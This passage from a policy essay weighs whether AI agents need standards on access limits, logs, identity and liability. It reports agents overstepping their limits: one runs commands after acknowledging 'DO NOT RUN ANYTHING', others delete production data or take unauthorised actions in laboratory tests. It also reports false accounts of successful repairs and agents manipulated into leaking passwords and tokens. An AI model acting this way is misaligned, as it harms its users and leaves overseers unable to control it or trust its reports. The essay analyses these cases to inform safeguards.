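Anthropic argues that browsing agents, coding agents and groups of cooperating agents differ in design and in the controls that suit them. It thinks outsiders will find it hard to standardise controls that depend on a particular product. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, similarly asks the US government to allow different approaches to safety. Some research supports them, since overreach by coding agents depended heavily on the software around the model, and different shopping models preferred different parts of the same page.

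The failures look more alike in their causes than in what the agents did. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by the login company Okta on agents that used the open-source platform OpenClaw and several models. Researchers asked one agent to complete a form for a fictitious business, and it typed all its stored passwords and keys into a visible field. Another refused to give an access token in a chat, but the researchers manipulated it into posting a screenshot that showed the token. A third handed over a token and then warned that someone should revoke it. Each leak was possible only because the agent held a secret it could read.

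Okta sells products that keep such secrets away from agents, and its researchers were looking for failures, so the tests don't show how common they are. The rebuilt incidents are stronger evidence that failures recur across vendors, because models from four companies all caused harm in the same 18 rebuilds.

Crane also lists earlier losses involving Cursor. He writes that in one case, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Crane is an angry customer and his list covers only one vendor, so it adds little evidence that such losses recur across the industry.

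The second premise holds fairly well for excessive access and false reports. It is weaker for poor product choices, where the errors differ from model to model.

### Old access-control mistakes

Many engineers would reject the third premise. In their view, agents have merely exposed mistakes that security experts have warned about for decades, and companies could prevent most of the damage by using access keys with narrow permissions and backups stored separately.

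People on several sides support parts of this view. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the PocketOS loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. Anthropic calls two problems in the tools that agents connect to, excessive access and careless handling of credentials, "familiar from earlier eras of software". Salomon and colleagues note that some agent failures are ordinary software defects. Flaws in Claude Code's confirmations and in the code editor Zed's permission checks received CVE numbers, and the makers patched them.

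Crane himself calls Railway's unrestricted keys a "2015-era oversight". After the deletion, he listed five things that should exist before any company markets a connection between agents and systems that can destroy data. Most of the five would be sensible even without agents.

| Crane's demand | Would it matter without agents? |
|---|---|
| A confirmation before destructive operations that an agent can't complete by itself | Partly: a confirmation also catches human slips, but a person doesn't usually need a test that software can't pass |
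| Keys that customers can limit by operation, environment and resource | Yes: a thief or a faulty script can misuse a broad key too |
| Backups stored away from the volume they protect | Yes: disks also fail |
| Published commitments on data recovery | Yes: any customer can lose data |
| Enforcement in the connected systems, not just in the agent's instructions | Hardly: an ordinary script has no such instructions |

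The first demand is hard to meet. Crane suggests, among other things, making someone type the volume's name, but an agent can do that. A text message to the founder's phone would work better, as long as the agent can't read his messages.

A legal version of the objection comes from the UK. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that four regulators, covering competition, finance, data protection and communications, agree that their existing rules apply to agents. On this view, the UK mostly needs coordination among regulators rather than new law.

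### What an agent adds to an old mistake

The best reply is that an agent chooses its own steps, works from a loosely worded mandate and uses a person's credentials. Each of these makes the old remedies harder to apply.

Least privilege requires someone to know which access a task needs. An engineer can read a fixed script and grant only the access it needs. With an agent, she has to grant access for steps the agent might choose later, after it reads files she hasn't seen. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST has therefore asked whether permissions should adapt while the agent works. CRA (2026), which represents computing researchers, calls current security models inadequate for autonomous agents and says it remains unclear how to delegate credentials to them.

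Anthropic's filing gives a good example of a loose mandate. A user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. Suppose the mailbox has 400 emails from the last month and 150 from that person, with 20 in both groups. The user wanted 20 emails deleted, but the agent deletes 400 + 150 − 20 = 530. The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one. Giving the agent narrower access would not have helped much, since it needed permission to delete mail under either reading.

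A backup would have restored the emails, so separate backups are a stronger remedy than least privilege in this case. But PocketOS's customers still lost a Saturday even though the company recovered its data, and a backup can't retrieve a password that an agent has sent to a stranger or cancel a fee that the agent has agreed to by email.

Borrowed credentials also hide who acted. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026), a Japanese report on NIST's August post, this can create privacy and legal problems, for example with financial transactions and medical records.

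Incident procedures have a related gap. Anthropic points out that US guidance defines a security incident partly as something done "without lawful authority", and that all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. An agent that deletes the wrong emails with a valid login fits neither that wording nor the examples. Anthropic's reading of the definition is persuasive, though it has some interest in describing such cases as failures in which "nothing malfunctioned", because its own models cause some of them. NIST seems to accept the problem. Its workshop report, as quoted by MeriTalk, warns that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

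The US guidance on control incidents has since filled part of this gap. According to the National Law Review, it treats the AI system as the source of the incident instead of the target, gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example, and adds a category for near misses.

### How much survives if the objection is right

Even if every case of lost data came from a key with broad access or a missing backup, as the objection holds, the first two premises would still stand, because they concern how much agents do and how they fail. The third would narrow to the claim that remedies exist but companies haven't applied them.

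Neglect of known precautions can also justify a standard. A small company that connects an agent to its hosting account may not know which of these precautions matter most. A short list could help, though most of it would come from existing security standards. The technology industry already wants roughly this approach. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 responses to NIST and found that the most common position was to add sections on agents to existing frameworks instead of creating a separate one.

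The objection doesn't cover failures that involve no access-control mistake, such as when an agent buys an overpriced tent within its budget or falsely reports a successful repair. The critics are partly right about attribution, since giving each user a separate account is an old rule that companies can extend to agents. But a separate account identifies the agent without showing which instruction it was following or what it had read.

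For coding agents, the argument would then lose much of its case for new limits but keep more of its case for logs. Nearly all of the third premise would still hold for purchasing agents, but the first premise has the least evidence there.

### What limits and logs can achieve

The main objection to limits is that an agent with very restricted access can't do its job. SC Media describes this as part of Okta's position. Anthropic makes the same point about approvals, arguing that a person who has to approve every action might as well do the task herself.

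This is a good argument against uniform limits, but a weaker one against limits that vary with what the agent can access, which Anthropic recommends. An agent that can write to production needs many more restrictions than one working in an isolated folder.

Biometric Update quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The systems around the model also have to control access. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, two research groups told NIST that attackers who adapt their methods get past defences against injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. The rebuilt incidents also suggest that checks on an agent's tools work better than instructions.

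A lower failure rate may still be too high. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that researchers at Princeton want 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for critical infrastructure. An agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day would fail, on average, once a day at 99.9% and once every 100 days at 99.999%. A buyer couldn't tell which of these to expect from a standard that requires only "appropriate limits".

Logs have a different weakness, because they can't settle what a shop must prove when it contests a refund. Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, points out that it is unclear whether the shop must prove that it sent the right goods or that the customer allowed the agent to buy them. A log can supply evidence on either point.

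Greenwood also notes that when an agent places an order, shops lose some of the evidence they usually use to detect fraud, such as the customer's typing pattern and device location. Fraud-detection software isn't yet ready to use the agent's identity and sequence of actions instead. This strengthens the case for logs, since without them a shop may know less about an agent's order than about a person's.

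He adds that regulators can't prescribe how an agent reaches its decisions, because nobody can check whether it complies. That is true, but the proposed limits, such as a $40 spending cap for an agent buying ink, work however the agent reaches its decisions.

### Incidents inside the laboratories

A standard for deployed products would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, or the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal. These were a laboratory's own agents, which no customer had bought or installed. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a British government test in July in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs with some safeguards switched off. Such a standard would probably not have covered those agents either. Rules for training and testing would have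 to cover them, as the voluntary US practices of October are now meant to do.

### Where firms need a common design

A company can set limits inside its own systems, but where its systems meet another company's, it usually needs that company's help. Cursor couldn't have narrowed the key that Railway issued, and a shop can't check a payment mandate in a format its software can't read. Greenwood warns that if Google and Mastercard play no part in a purchase, the shop may have no Verifiable Intent record to rely on.

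Participants in a discussion reported in Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* compared shared protocols for agents to those of the early internet. The comparison is fair for messages, permissions and receipts that pass between companies, because these are useless unless both sides can read them. It is little help in deciding how a company should isolate its own agents. Cognition, which makes coding agents, wants separate virtual machines for this because containers, the lighter alternative, share the core of one operating system. Another company might reasonably choose differently for an agent that only reads files.

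The fifth premise is therefore strongest for connections between firms. Inside a firm, a standard would have to do better than pressure from liability, insurance and competition.

### Liability

A company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it and can choose the cheapest method, whereas a standard may require a method that suits it badly. But liability works only to the extent that the company actually pays. A precaution saves the company money if

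cost of the precaution < harm prevented × share of that harm the company must pay

Suppose the provider of a shopping agent could spend $500,000 a year on better checks and prevent 100,000 wrong orders that cost customers $36 each, or $3.6 million in total. The provider would pay for the checks if it had to cover every loss, but if only one customer in 100 demands compensation, it pays out $36,000, so skipping the checks is cheaper.

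Liability should work better for a deleted production database, because the loss is large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. The victim still has to show what happened, which again requires a log. A contract may also limit what the host or the agent's provider owes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also expects disputes over how the law on principals and their agents applies to AI, and over how courts should use industry standards to judge negligence.

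### Insurance

An insurer could spread good practice without a regulator by charging less to companies that limit what their access keys permit and test their backups. To set the price, it would need to know how often agents cause losses, and it can't get that rate from the incident catalogues.

Insurers may instead refuse to cover the risk. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) refers to a wave of insurance exclusions. The organisation has an interest in the subject because it develops credentials related to agent safety and insurance. Its comment is weak evidence of a general trend. If such exclusions became common, insurers would have no reason to inspect their customers' agents.

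### Competition

Anthropic believes market incentives broadly favour security, because large companies and regulated industries want guarantees before they let agents do sensitive work. A bank with its own security team can probably get such guarantees.

A small company is in a weaker position. In the session study by Tang and colleagues, hard-to-reverse damage occurred about once in 1,900 sessions. Two developers each running one session every working day would complete about 500 sessions a year, so at that rate they would see such damage about once in four years. With a product twice as safe, they would see it about once in eight years, and they would probably change products before they could notice the difference. Price isn't a reliable guide either, since Crane had paid for what he considered the best model on the market.

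Competition would work better if buyers could compare products. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI laboratories, asks the government to develop repeatable tests of reliability and resistance to prompt injection. A shared test is a kind of standard, but it lets companies choose how to pass.

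Liability, insurance and competition therefore all depend on information that standards for logs and tests could provide. Standards can also influence liability and insurance. Wallsten and Oh Lam predict that courts will treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and that government buyers and insurers will write it into their requirements. A company could then have to follow a standard that is officially voluntary.

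### Fixing a specification too early

If so, a bad choice now could do serious harm. Anthropic warns that detailed rules may lock in designs before anyone knows which work best, especially for groups of agents that delegate tasks to one another. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, so even the scope of a rule is open to dispute. *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information* (2026), from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes a warning against a rigid framework that would "force new innovations into ill-fitting categories".

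For example, a standard written in early 2025 might well have required a person to approve every command. Companies would still have to follow that rule now, even though approval fatigue is a known problem and frequent prompts have made approval less effective.

The best answer is to specify results and leave the method open. For example, the rule "An agent working on a test copy must not be able to delete production data" would remain sensible whether a company uses virtual machines, access keys with limited permissions or something that doesn't exist yet. A tester could also check compliance by trying to make an agent delete production data from the test copy's environment.

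The institute prefers regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. These could show which limits work before anyone makes them compulsory. In the meantime, they would not help customers whose agents are already running outside the sandbox.

### Compliance on paper

A company can satisfy a vague rule without making its agent safer. If a standard requires human approval, the company can add an "allow" button and record every click. When the agent later deletes the wrong folder, the company can defend itself with the record of the customer's approval, even though the button didn't prevent the mistake. @IT reports a related concern from NIST, that relying too heavily on approvals may weaken accountability.

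Testing the product itself would make this harder. An inspector could put an agent in a reconstruction of a past incident, such as the Replit test run that wipes a shared database, and check the database afterwards. Developers would soon train their agents on any published reconstruction, so the inspector would regularly need new ones. Testing this way would cost more than reading a policy document.

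### Small firms and the cost of standards

Compliance costs small companies more per developer than large ones. A $50,000 audit comes to $50 per developer at a company with 1,000 developers and $10,000 at a company with five. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, ACT, an association of app makers, was the only respondent to warn NIST directly that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

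Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think large firms control the process now, because the responses came from companies in many parts of the industry, and no part is concentrated enough for its firms to dictate the result. They worry more about what happens after NIST chooses a design. Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and others have each proposed ways to identify agents. Everyone else will have to build products that work with the chosen design, and the company that created it may keep an advantage for years.

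A standard could reduce the burden by exempting agents that can't reach anything valuable. It should not exempt companies merely because they are small. PocketOS was a small business, and so were the rental firms that lost their bookings.

### Identification that shuts out rivals

NIST wants each agent to have its own identity so that people can trace its actions. On the open web, that identity also lets a shop block the agent. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, but Amazon also sells through its own assistant and could block a competitor's agent much more easily if that agent identified itself.

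Anthropic, whose own agent browses the web, says identity standards should serve "accountability, not gatekeeping". It accepts that site owners should be able to tell when an agent is visiting for a user and say how they want agents to behave. These measures help an honest shop limit traffic or forbid automated purchases of scarce tickets, but they don't stop a dominant shop from admitting only its own agent.

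As a compromise, an agent could show each shop a certificate proving that a registered company is responsible for it, without naming the company. A card network or court could learn the name if a dispute arose. But a shop could still refuse all such certificates, and it would find it harder to recognise a company whose agents had misbehaved before.

Whether a shop should be allowed to exclude rivals' agents is a matter for contract and competition law, and no identity standard can settle it. A standard should avoid prejudging the question by accident, for example by treating a shop's refusal of an agent as proof that the agent is unsafe.

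### Who wants what

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, wants governments to promote open standards that industry supports, Dille reports. ITI favours a risk-based approach that adapts existing frameworks to each use, according to ExecutiveGov. In February 2026, it also encouraged NIST to give more guidance on agents, according to Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks* (2026). NIST's own initiative also favours industry-led standards, ExecutiveGov (2026) reports.

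| Who | What they ask for | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | Open, industry-led standards that vary with risk | Companies that choose to |
| NIST | Access controls outside the model | Companies that choose to |
| TechNet | No "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements" | Companies that choose to |
| Anthropic | Shared definitions and tests, with open protocols | Companies that choose to |
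| Crane | Five minimum protections before a vendor markets agent access | Every such vendor, though he names no enforcer |
| Greenwood | Clear rules on the checks a shop must make and the proof it needs | Shops and agent providers, under law or industry rules |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Sandboxes, and protection from antitrust law for companies that cooperate on safety | Nobody |

The institute's antitrust proposal deserves more attention than its opposition to rigid rules. Competitors that exchange information can violate antitrust law, and the US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on such cooperation in December 2024. A separate policy from 2014 encourages companies to share technical warnings about cyber threats, but the institute says the policy's definition needs to include prompt injection patterns and poisoned training data. It would also be useful to extend the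 policy to harmful actions that involve no attacker, since these caused most of the harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also proposes a technical system to oversee agents as they run, intervene when necessary and report incidents.

The clearest calls for regulation come from people who work on payments, including Greenwood and the lawyer Judie Rinearson. This makes sense because a shop and a customer who have never met can't negotiate who pays for an agent's mistake. Greenwood would accept clear rules from either a regulator or an industry body.

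Customers, whose money the agents spend, are less well represented in this debate. The filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam list come mostly from technology companies, trade associations and research groups. The list includes the California Privacy Protection Agency but no obvious consumer organisation. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for businesses, is sympathetic to new rules for agents but doesn't represent customers. Its *Agentic AI Demands a New Governance Playbook* argues that earlier frameworks assumed AI would assist people rather than act for them.
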